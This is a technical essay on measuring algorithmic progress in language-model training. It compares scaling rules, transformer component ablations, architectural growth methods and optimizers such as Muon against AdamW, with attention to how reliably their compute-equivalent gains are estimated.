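Correcting the Kaplan rule produces a different kind of scale dependence from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, whose fitted line is steeper. The correction leaves the best attainable exponent unchanged, at about 0.15 with these constants. A developer who follows the Kaplan rule trains on too little text and falls further behind the best attainable loss as the compute budget grows, with the reducible loss eventually falling with an exponent of only 0.076. Correcting the rule saves at most a fifth of the compute between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, but most of it at 10^24 FLOP.

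A small experiment could still have exposed the error. Porian and colleagues recovered the exponent of 0.50 from runs of at most 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP by measuring how the best model size changes with compute. That relationship is visible at small scale, even though the benefit of scaling model size correctly is not.

### How firm the numbers are

The constants that Gundlach and colleagues used fit the data badly. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published graph and traced the poor fit to a fitting program that stopped too early and to rounding in the published results. Rounding β from 0.285 to 0.28 inflates the text term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. The original fit implies that Chinchilla should have had around 70 tokens per parameter, while the refitted one gives about 20, which agrees with the other two methods. The last column of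 the table is therefore the better estimate, and the gain at 10^24 FLOP is closer to 8 than to 18.

The Kaplan rule can be read in two ways. At 10^21 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues' version gives a model of 7.7 billion parameters, but Hoffmann and colleagues give 4.68 billion. The original formula uses the compute a run would need with very small batches, and training at the batch size that Kaplan and colleagues favoured takes twice as much. Halving the compute before applying the formula gives exactly 4.68 billion. On this reading, the gain at 10^24 FLOP falls to about 9 with the original constants and about 4 with the refitted ones.

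The bottom rows also apply the loss formula where it has the least support. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because their losses were far higher than the formula predicts, for unknown reasons. If such losses are typical of starved models, the true gains are larger than the table shows. More recent work gives further grounds for caution:

- *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the formula to runs with a single ratio of tokens to parameters. At other ratios, it explained on average only 78 per cent of the variation in loss.
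- *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that links the two terms. On one full collection of training runs it roughly halved the error of the Chinchilla formula within the fitted range, but did hardly better at the farthest extrapolation.

The advice to scale model size and training text together has held up better than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several ways and found the advice robust. However, Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend in their own data, which suggests that their rule may also overestimate the best model size at very large budgets, though by less than the older rule did.

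### Whether developers followed the Kaplan rule

M(C) measures the efficiency lost by following the Kaplan rule exactly, and Gundlach and colleagues say it is unclear which recipe many developers used. The large models of the time suggest that developers kept the number of training tokens fixed as models grew. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher had between 175 and 280 billion parameters, and all three were trained on 300 billion tokens. At GPT-3's compute budget, the formulas above give a model of about 510 billion parameters and only 0.2 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 1.7 tokens per parameter. Ho and colleagues still consider that ratio close to the Kaplan rule, and Porian and colleagues say the rule influenced GPT-3's size.

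The loss formula can also be applied to the models as their developers built them. In each range below, the lower figure uses the refitted constants and the higher figure uses the original constants.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute used, relative to the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.6 to 3 times |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 2 to 4 times |
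| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 3 to 6 times |

Ho and colleagues reached a similar range with a different method. They compared the best losses under the two sets of scaling laws and found a 1.75-fold gain at the scale of GPT-2 and a fourfold gain at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The historical saving was thus probably between twofold and sixfold for the largest models. It still grew with scale, but more slowly than the formula for M(C) implies.

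### Training past the optimum

Developers now often choose smaller models and more training text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, whereas Kaplan's rule favored larger models. A smaller model takes more compute to train to a given loss but less to use, because the compute per token grows with the parameter count. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) included the compute for use in the calculation and found that a developer who expects around a billion requests should train a smaller model on more text. In their own training runs, quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter.

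Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, about 290 per parameter, and Google trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 8 trillion, nearly 900 per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), which gives these token counts, argues that training on so many tokens per parameter is even more worthwhile when the model makes many attempts at each problem.

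A training run like that of Llama 2 takes 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. By a rough estimate from the refitted formula, a compute-optimal model could reach the same loss with about 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, but it would have 20 billion parameters and need nearly three times as much compute per token in use. The smaller Llama-like model makes up for its extra training compute after processing about 1.5 trillion tokens. Sardana and colleagues warn that formulas fitted at ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimate the benefit of extra text at extreme ratios, so the real break-even point may be later.

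Measured by training compute alone, this choice has a gain of about 0.5, although it saves money for a developer with many users. The same measure understates the harm of the Kaplan rule. In the example at 10^24 FLOP, the oversized model takes 18 times as much compute to train as its compute-optimal equivalent and about a hundred times as much per token to run. If later developers overtrain their models and earlier ones did not, an estimate based on the training compute of released models will also understate the rate of algorithmic progress.

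## Small changes to the transformer

Since 2017, developers have also altered the transformer itself, mostly by replacing one small part at a time. If any gains are scale-invariant, these are the likeliest. The two transformers that Gundlach and colleagues compared with the LSTM differ in four such parts:

- The feed-forward layers used to multiply a token's numbers x by a matrix W, pass the result through a fixed curve such as GeLU, and multiply by a second matrix W₂. SwiGLU, which *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced, computes (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂ instead. Swish is a similar curve, and the extra matrix V produces a second list of numbers that multiplies the first entry by entry.
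- Normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size. LayerNorm subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm only divides by their root mean square. The 2017 design normalised after each layer F had added its output, Norm(x + F(x)). Current designs normalise only the layer's input, x + F(Norm(x)).
- The 2017 transformer marked positions by adding a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to each token. Rotary encoding instead rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. As *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) explains, the match between a query at position m and a key at position n then depends on position only through the distance m − n.
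- After the warmup, the learning rate used to fall with the inverse square root of the number of steps. It now often follows half a cosine wave down to a small fraction of its peak.

Developers adopted these parts largely because they worked in tests. SwiGLU is standard in Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. But according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the theoretical reasons for its success are still poorly understood.

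### Single gains and joint gains

Gundlach and colleagues took a nearly modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time, and measured each gain at a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Sine and cosine positions to rotary | 1.44 |
| RMSNorm after each layer to RMSNorm before it | 1.87 |
| LayerNorm before each layer to RMSNorm before it | 1.09 |
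| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

The change of optimizer also gained less than a factor of 2. The gains from the four parts multiply to 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old-style one, which reverts all four parts at once. For the total gain over the LSTM, multiplying the single gains gives 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

The two shortfalls are the same one, because the predicted 21.7 is the same 3.55 multiplied by a roughly sixfold gain from the LSTM to the old-style transformer. The LSTM comparison therefore adds no separate evidence that gains don't multiply.

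The size of the shortfall also depends on how one measures it. The joint gain of 1.33 comes from lines fitted to the scaling runs, whereas the single gains come from individual training runs. In a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues give the joint gain from individual training curves as 2.7, which is only a quarter below the predicted 3.55. Forethought cites the larger gap, 3.5 against 1.3, as evidence that scale-invariant changes matter less than one might imagine. The smaller gap, which compares like with like, is much weaker evidence for this.

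We should still expect some shortfall, because components work together. Suppose two changes double efficiency when a model has both, but either one alone does nothing. Removing either one from a modern model then halves its efficiency, so multiplying the two measured effects gives a factor of 4. The pair is worth only a factor of 2, because the multiplication counts the same benefit twice. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in the original Model T.

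Adding components to an old model one at a time can overstate their total gain for the opposite reason. If two changes fix the same problem, each helps on its own, but the second adds little after the first. A removal test would then understate both, because the remaining change would still fix the problem. The gain from a single change therefore depends on the rest of the training setup as well as on the scale of the run.

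### A second set of ablations

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) added components to a small copy of GPT-2 and trained every version for 50,000 steps. They defined the gain as 50,000 divided by the number of steps a modified model needed to match the baseline's final loss. If a modified model never reached that loss, they compared the two at the modified model's lowest loss.

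| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary positions | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Here the measured joint gains, 3.48 and 1.80, are close to the products of the three single gains, 3.65 and 1.92.

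Sanderson and colleagues classify the first three changes as compute-independent, meaning they help at every scale, and the last two as compute-dependent, meaning they help mainly in large runs. Taken literally, the table contradicts the compute-independent label, because the joint gain falls by almost half when the model roughly doubles in size.

The figures for the larger model are hard to trust, however. Sparse attention, in which each token looks at only some of the earlier ones, reached a loss of 3.418 against the baseline's 3.542. By the study's definition, a lower loss than the baseline should give a gain above 1, but the study reports 0.96. Rotary encoding's lead in loss also grew, from 0.07 in the smaller model to 0.14 in the larger one, while its reported gain shrank. Results from two model sizes with such inconsistencies cannot show whether the gains rise or fall with model size.

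The study has a further weakness as evidence about large-scale innovations. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Henry Josephson, one of its researchers, used it to argue that the most valuable advances need a lot of compute to develop and validate. A commenter on the forum version of Josephson's article objected that the experiments had tested only one supposedly compute-dependent change, multi-query attention, which is meant to make a finished model more efficient to run. The experiments did not measure that benefit. The objection concerned the first version of the paper, and the later version adds sparse attention. But the largest gains it lists, 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, still come from other researchers' published results. Josephson acknowledges that the classification rests partly on a reading of the literature, not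 on tests at several scales.

### Whether the small gains stay constant

The scaling runs behind the LSTM comparison are better evidence. The exponents of the old-style and modern transformers, 0.089 and 0.093, were close enough for Gundlach and colleagues to call the changes scale-invariant. With the fitted coefficients, however, the general formula for the gain gives

f(C) = (74.9 / 86.2)^(1/0.093) · C^(1 − 0.089/0.093) ≈ 0.22 · C^0.043

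The gain is then about 1.1 at 10^16 FLOP, 1.3 at 10^18, 1.6 at 10^20 and nearly 2 at 10^22. It rises by 10 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the LSTM-to-transformer gain nearly doubles. Such a slope is easy to overlook over the one or two orders of magnitude in the experiment, but over six it compounds to a factor of 1.8.

These figures are sensitive to rounding. The published exponents have three decimals, so the true gap between them could be from 0.003 to 0.005. If the gain at 10^16 FLOP stays fixed, the gain at 10^22 FLOP is between 1.7 and 2.3. The starting level is also uncertain. At a loss of 5.3, the rounded constants give a gain of 0.98, but Gundlach and colleagues report 1.33. If the starting level is 1.33 and the slope is the same, the gain at 10^22 FLOP would be about 2.6.

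Gundlach and colleagues reverted all the changes together, so their experiment also doesn't show how each one scales. They infer from the small joint difference that no single change shifts the exponent noticeably, but a gain that grows with scale could offset one that shrinks. They did not run scaling experiments on each component.

Tests at larger sizes offer some evidence, although they measure whether a change improves a common baseline, not how its benefit varies with scale. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) found that many published modifications brought no improvement when tested in a common setting. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 19 newer changes on a baseline that already had rotary encoding, SwiGLU and RMSNorm. They trained each version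 with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. Six changes seemed to help, six hurt, and seven made no clear difference. Only two of the improvements remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues then retrained some of the versions at 3 billion parameters. All seven promising changes that finished training still beat the baseline, and their average lead rose from about 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. This could mean that the gains grow with scale, but the 3-billion-parameter baseline was a single run, and an unlucky run would raise every lead. The larger runs also used only 2.5 times as much compute, which is too narrow a range to establish a trend. The ranking of the seven changes at 1.2 billion parameters did not predict their ranking at 3 billion.

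### Gains that loss per FLOP misses

Some changes matter mainly because a large training run would fail, exceed the available memory or take too long without them. In a small experiment, they may help little or not at all.

One such change is to normalise before each layer instead of after it. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) proved that when normalisation comes after each layer, the gradients near the output, which determine how far the parameters move, are large at the start of training. A high learning rate then makes training unstable, so developers had to warm up the learning rate slowly. With normalisation before each layer, the gradients are well behaved, and experiments without the warmup got comparable results in much less training time.

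HybridNorm, one of the two secure improvements that Zhao and colleagues found at 1.2 billion parameters, normalises the input of the attention layers but the output of the feed-forward layers. At 3 billion parameters, with 28 layers instead of 24, all three training runs broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Zhao and colleagues used the same settings at both sizes, so a lower learning rate might have prevented this. Because the larger model never reached the target with those settings, its compute-equivalent gain is undefined.

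Small experiments can reveal such problems if researchers look for them. One common failure comes from attention scores that grow too large. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced it in small models by raising the learning rate. Without a remedy, larger models failed at lower learning rates. With normalised queries and keys, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, about a thousand times the rate Zhao and colleagues used at that size. A comparison of small models at ordinary learning rates could miss most of this benefit.

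Other changes save memory or time. Attention normally runs as several parallel copies, called heads, each storing its own keys and values for the earlier text. In multi-query attention, the heads share one set. Sanderson and colleagues cite the original tests, in which training took about as long as before but the decoder's time per generated token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. The saving matters more for larger models and longer texts, where the stored keys and values can be the main bottleneck.

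FlashAttention computes the same attention function in blocks that fit into a chip's small, fast memory, which avoids slow transfers to and from the main memory. It uses essentially the same number of FLOP, so the formal gain is 1. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, FlashAttention cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one. It also makes it practical to use sequences about four times as long.

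The small ablations generally don't cover long texts. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain from rotary encoding on sequences of 128 tokens and expect the gain to depend on sequence length. Developers rely on extensions of rotary encoding so that current models can handle texts hundreds or thousands of times longer.

Models with similar loss can also differ greatly in ability, as with Mamba. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of attention that does not make the weights on earlier tokens add up to one. Its loss was only 2.4 per cent above the baseline's, but its average benchmark score was 16 percentage points lower.

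### Growing a model during training

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) looks for architectural changes that steepen the scaling line. It divides a transformer's layers into three roughly equal parts and varies how the middle part works.

The simplest change is a boundary operator, a step before the middle part, between repeated passes through it, and before the last part. It replaces the network's current state h with

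Norm(h) + α · e

where e is the output of the first part and α is a fixed weight. Recursion, or looping, sends each token through the middle part more than once, using the same parameters each time. In model growth, training starts with two passes through the middle part and switches to four partway through. The extra passes can reuse the existing parameters or start as copies that then train separately.

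Chen and colleagues trained each design at budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP and calculated its gain over a standard transformer.

| Design | Gain at 10^18 FLOP | Gain at 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper standard transformer | about 1.08 | about 1.08 |
| Boundary operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator and two passes with separate parameters | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| The same, growing to four passes | 1.30 | 1.55 |

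The extra depth alone gives a constant gain, while the boundary operator and growth give gains that increase with compute. Reusing parameters reduces the gain by a roughly constant factor. The growing model with shared parameters had a gain of 1.36 at 10^20 FLOP but stores no more parameters than the standard transformer.

Recursion does better when text is scarce. When trained on only 100 million distinct tokens, repeated ten times, larger models began to memorise the text. Increasing the number of recursive passes instead matched the larger models' best loss with 2.2 times less compute.

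Chen and colleagues attribute the growing gains to wasted depth. When normalisation comes before each layer, the running total gets larger from layer to layer, so later layers change it by an ever smaller fraction. The boundary operator resets the total's size. Growth avoids running extra layers early in training, when the network is still learning simple patterns. Larger models in the study have more layers, so both kinds of waste should increase with scale. One test supports this account, because the boundary operator's gain became constant when the experimenters enlarged models only in width. Normalisation before each layer made deep transformers easier to train, but it may have a drawback that grows with depth.

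The result depends on careful tuning. Chen and colleagues tuned every design separately, and when they gave the boundary-operator model the standard transformer's settings, its advantage in the exponent disappeared. Poor tuning can therefore hide a difference in exponents and could also create one, a concern that applies to the LSTM comparison too.

The gain from the growing model rises by only about 9 per cent per tenfold increase in compute, almost the same rate as the 10 per cent implied by the constants for the old-style and modern transformers. Chen and colleagues describe their slope as a better exponent, while Gundlach and colleagues describe theirs as no real change, so the two studies differ mainly in how they interpret similar results.

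To check the extrapolation, Chen and colleagues trained a 7.4-billion-parameter growing model at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about eight times the largest budget in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 below the prediction. They estimate a 1.8-fold gain at that budget and project a 2.7-fold gain at 10^25 FLOP. But they checked only the growing model's line and extrapolated the standard transformer's, and the projection extends almost four orders of magnitude beyond the check. The 7.4-billion model also matched the estimated benchmark score of a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 while using roughly 20 times less compute. Most of that saving must come from other improvements since 2020, including better training text, because the new architecture accounts for less than a factor of 2.

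## Optimizers

The optimizer is the rule that uses prediction errors to adjust a model's parameters. A new optimizer can reduce the compute needed to train a model without changing its design. Researchers have measured this gain at several model sizes, with conflicting results. As models grow, the published gains of Muon, a recent optimizer, over the standard method stay near 2x, stay near 1.4x, or fall from 1.4x to 1.1x, depending on the study.

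### How an optimizer computes an update

Training goes in steps. In each step the network predicts the tokens of one batch of text, and the computer works out the gradient g, which gives for each parameter how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves every parameter w a little way in the opposite direction:

w_new = w − η · g

Here η is the learning rate. A batch is a small sample of the text, so the gradient is noisy. Most versions of SGD therefore replace g with a running average of recent gradients, called momentum.

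SGD applies the same learning rate to every parameter, although some gradients are far larger than others. AdamW, the default for language models for most of the past decade, corrects for this with two running averages per parameter:

m_new = β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

v_new = β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²

w_new = w − η · m_new / (√v_new + ε) − η · λ · w

The average gradient m sets the direction, and dividing by the root of the average squared gradient v evens out the step sizes. The constants β₁ and β₂ determine how long the averages remember, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. (The full rule also corrects m and v for starting at zero.)

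AdamW treats the parameters as a long list of unrelated numbers, but most of them belong to matrices that turn one list of numbers into another. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes use of this. Any gradient matrix G equals a product UΣV^T, where U and V hold perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the strength of the gradient along each of them. Muon sets all the strengths to 1 and updates the weight matrix W with what remains:

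W_new = W − η · UV^T

Muon gives weak directions in the gradient as much weight as strong ones. For example, a two-by-two gradient with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has strength 4 along the direction (1, 1) and 2 along (1, −1). On its first step, AdamW divides each entry by its own size, which makes both rows (1, 1) and removes the second direction. Muon produces the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have equal strength in both directions.

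In practice, Muon uses the momentum average instead of the raw gradient, adds weight decay, and approximates UV^T with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. AdamW still updates the embedding table and some other parameters.

Shampoo, from 2018, is the older method behind this idea. It keeps a running average L of GG^T and a running average R of G^TG, which record how the gradients of different rows and columns vary together, and it updates with L^(−1/4) · G · R^(−1/4). As Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, point out, Shampoo turns into Muon if the averages remember only the current gradient:

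(UΣ^(−1/2)U^T) · (UΣV^T) · (VΣ^(−1/2)V^T) = UV^T

SOAP uses L and R to find a better set of axes, rotates the gradient into them, applies Adam's rule there, and rotates the result back. Shampoo and SOAP need much more memory than AdamW. Muon needs less than AdamW because it doesn't store v.

### From SGD to AdamW

For very small models, the gain from switching from SGD to AdamW looks scale-invariant. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers with both optimizers and found little difference in the scaling exponent. However, SGD was less stable, and its curve bent slightly near the start.

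They also found it almost impossible to scale SGD with batches of more than 128 sequences, or about 16,000 tokens. Large training runs use batches of millions of tokens so that many chips can work at once. If the limit held for large models, a developer using SGD would need hundreds of times as many sequential steps. The experiment supports a constant gain per FLOP for models of up to a few tens of millions of parameters, but AdamW's advantage in training time probably grows with the size of the run.

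### Three measurements of Muon's gain

*Muon Is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu et al., 2025) reported that Muon needs about half as much compute as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall et al., 2025) tested eleven optimizers and found a smaller gain that shrinks as models grow. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen et al., 2025) found a gain between those two that did not shrink as models grew.

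| Study | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Muon's gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 400 million to 1.5 billion | about 20 | about 2 throughout |
| Wen and colleagues | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 20 to 160 | up to 1.4, falling to 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | 20 | about 1.4 throughout |

Wen and colleagues measured the gain at a fixed model size. They fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different numbers of training tokens, then used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss. Because model size is fixed, the ratio of tokens is also the ratio of compute, apart from the optimizer's own arithmetic, which they estimate at under 10 per cent in a good implementation.

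They attribute most claims of a twofold gain to badly tuned baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe from GPT-3 made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. They also object that Liu and colleagues gave different optimizers the same settings and judged them partly on unfinished runs, which can mislead because loss curves can cross more than once as the learning rate falls towards the end of training.

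Their own tuning was much more thorough. For each optimizer, at six combinations of model size and training length, they changed one setting at a time until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They then retuned only the settings whose best value depended on scale. They extrapolated the settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models from smaller runs. Muon and SOAP were only about 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at that size, and Muon's average benchmark score after the longest run was no better (67.0 against 67.2). They predicted from a curve fitted to 16 runs that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

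The disagreement is over a small slope in the gain as compute increases. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, training a model with 1.2 billion parameters takes about 85 times as much compute as training one with 130 million. If the gain falls from 1.4 to 1.1 over that range, it shrinks as C^(−0.05), where C is compute. This would follow if AdamW's scaling exponent were about 5 per cent larger than Muon's.

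Qiu and colleagues used the same model shapes as this study but thoroughly tuned the settings only for the smallest model, then used a scaling rule to calculate them for the larger ones. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a gain of around 1.4. The gain vanished quickly when the researchers kept the learning rate and weight decay fixed as models grew.

### How the settings should change with width

The scaling rule has two parts. One sets the learning rate using muP (maximal update parameterization), a method for choosing settings so that each training step changes a layer's output by about the same amount regardless of the layer's width. Width is how many numbers the layer handles for each token.

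Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. AdamW changes every weight by about the learning rate η, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so doubling the width doubles the effect of a step. The learning rate must then fall as 1/width. Muon's update UV^T never lengthens the vector it multiplies, however wide the matrix is. Its learning rate therefore scales only with √(outputs/inputs) and stays the same when both dimensions double.

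The best amount of weight decay also depends on model width. In the AdamW rule, each step removes a fraction η · λ of every weight, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. Qiu and colleagues found that the best fraction falls as about 1/width for all the optimizers they tested. With AdamW, λ can stay constant because η already falls as 1/width, but Muon's η does not fall, so its λ must fall as about 1/width instead.

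Muon's gain may have shrunk with scale because its weight decay, λ, was held fixed. In their tuning test, Wen and colleagues found that AdamW's weight decay needed retuning as scale changed but Muon's did not, so they used one λ for Muon at every size. With λ fixed, no learning rate can be right for both the step size and the decay. When Qiu and colleagues deliberately shrank both Muon's learning rate and its weight decay as 1/width, the gain at 1.4 billion parameters dropped below 1.1, close to the disputed result. Under their full rule, doubling or halving either setting did not lower the loss.

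*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. It again found a gain of about 10 per cent for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. The gain rose to between 20 and 30 per cent with Hyperball, which replaces weight decay by rescaling each weight matrix to a fixed overall size after every step. In many layers, normalisation cancels the effect of the matrix's size, so only its direction affects the output. Weight decay then matters mainly because it controls the size and therefore how far each step turns the matrix. Hyperball fixes that angle directly. With Hyperball, the best learning rate also changed less as models grew, by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2 to 4.

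*HyperTransfer* (2026) converts the settings of a Hyperball run into settings for the ordinary optimizer, and vice versa. In a model of 500 million parameters trained on 70 billion tokens, the converted runs had almost the same loss as the originals throughout training. This suggests that Hyperball is not a better optimizer in its own right, since ordinary Muon can apparently match Muon with Hyperball, given the right schedule of settings.

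On this reading, the gain from Muon is constant, but the gain from the rule for scaling its settings grows with model size. The rule gives no gain at 190 million parameters, where the settings have just been tuned, but at 1.4 billion its gain is equivalent to having about 1.3 times the compute. The gain from the Chinchilla rule depends on scale in the same way.

### How small errors in loss become large errors in compute

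These comparisons depend on very small differences in loss. If loss falls as C^(−a), then for small errors

relative error in compute = (1/a) · relative error in loss

Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of a as low as 0.05. At that value, a 2 per cent error in loss becomes a 40 per cent error in compute, or nearly 50 per cent without the small-error approximation. A 2 per cent tuning error could therefore make an optimizer with a true gain of 1.4 look no better than AdamW.

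An error in the loss distorts the estimated compute more in large runs, because the reducible loss L − E shrinks with scale while the irreducible loss E stays fixed. An error of δ changes the estimate by a fraction of about δ / (a · (L − E)), where a is the scaling exponent. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their modern transformer, an error of 0.01 changes the estimate by 4 per cent when the reducible loss is 2.5 and by 18 per cent when it is 0.6.

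Errors of this size could change the result at 1.2 billion parameters. By the Chinchilla loss formula, the difference between a gain of 1.1 and one of 1.4 at that size is about 0.03 in loss after 24 billion tokens and less than 0.02 after 193 billion. Wen and colleagues counted a setting as independent of scale if one value stayed within 0.0064 of the best loss in every case they tested, and that tolerance is a third or more of the smaller difference. They checked their extrapolated settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW, where the loss was within 0.003 of the best, so they could have missed an error in Muon's settings.

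The steady gain of 1.4 was measured only over a 54-fold range of compute, up to about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, and at a single ratio of tokens to parameters. Qiu and colleagues warn that muP can set the learning rate too high when width grows more than tenfold. Their batches were small, at about 130,000 tokens, and they expect larger batches to favour Muon more.

### Fitting exponents

A researcher could also fit a scaling law to each optimizer and compare the exponents, as with the LSTM and the transformer. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* that this is unreliable when the optimizers are so close. In over 250 runs, they trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter, and fitted the Chinchilla formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to each optimizer separately.

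| Optimizer | α | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.49 | 0.38 | 2.11 |
| Muon | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.90 |
| SOAP | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.00 |

Taken literally, these constants imply contradictory trends. The exponent for compute-optimal training, αβ/(α + β), is 0.21 for AdamW and 0.16 for Muon, so AdamW should catch up as compute grows. But the irreducible loss, which should not depend on the optimizer, is 2.11 for AdamW and 1.90 for Muon. No amount of compute would get AdamW below 2.11, so Muon's gain should eventually be infinite.

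Over a narrow range of sizes, a larger A with a steeper α gives almost the same curve as a smaller A with a flatter α. When the researchers left out one run at a time and refitted, AdamW's A came out at 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612. The prediction that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters also rests on separate fits and deserves little weight for the same reason.

Volkova and colleagues instead fit A, B, E and the exponents to AdamW, keep them for every other optimizer, and give each optimizer only two numbers of its own:

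L = E + A / (ρ_N · N)^α + B / (ρ_D · D)^β

If an optimizer reaches a given loss with N parameters and D tokens, AdamW needs ρ_N · N parameters and ρ_D · D tokens to reach the same loss. Since compute is 6ND, the optimizer's compute-equivalent gain is ρ_N · ρ_D, listed in the last column below.

| Optimizer | Model family | ρ_N | ρ_D | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | OLMo | 0.96 | 2.08 | 2.0 |
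| Muon | Llama | 1.02 | 1.41 | 1.4 |
| SOAP | OLMo | 0.95 | 2.57 | 2.4 |
| SOAP | Llama | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.7 |
| Shampoo | OLMo | 0.95 | 1.55 | 1.5 |
| Shampoo | Llama | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.1 |

Nearly all of Muon's benefit comes from learning more per token. Its gain is 2.0 in one model family and 1.4 in the other, and the two families also differ in their training text and some architectural details. Part of the disagreement over whether the gain is 2 or 1.4 may therefore come from differences in the models and training text rather than in how carefully researchers tuned the training.

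The formula makes these gains constant, so the fit alone cannot show that real gains are scale-invariant. A prediction test provides better evidence: when fitted to models below 1 billion parameters, the shared formula predicted the losses at 1.5 billion with less than half the error of the separate fits. But it does worse within the fitted range, where its reported error for Muon is at least six times that of the separate fit. The exponents may therefore differ somewhat, but experiments of this size are too imprecise for the difference to be extrapolated.

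### Larger models and larger batches

The largest published comparison comes from Nvidia. Khona and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One had 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. Another had 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Each run used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, over 200 times as much as Qiu and colleagues' largest run.

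Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on both models. On the larger one, its batch size was twice AdamW's (50 million tokens against 25 million), and its average benchmark score was higher in coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower in mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). The experimenters chose Muon's learning rate by matching the typical size of its updates to AdamW's, a method that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect. If AdamW was well tuned, this method would have worsened Muon's results.

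These runs are evidence against the gain vanishing by 7 billion parameters, but they can't distinguish a 1.1-fold gain from a 1.4-fold one, because nobody measured how much more compute AdamW would have needed to match them. The same is true of an 8-billion-parameter test by Wen, Dang and colleagues, in which Muon with Hyperball reached a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's after 159 billion tokens. By the Chinchilla formula, AdamW would need roughly 1.7 to 2.1 times as many tokens to close that gap, but the researchers picked the settings for both runs by hand. Developers have also adopted Muon for some of their biggest models, including Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Their choice suggests that Muon is worth using at that scale, but it doesn't show how large the gain is.

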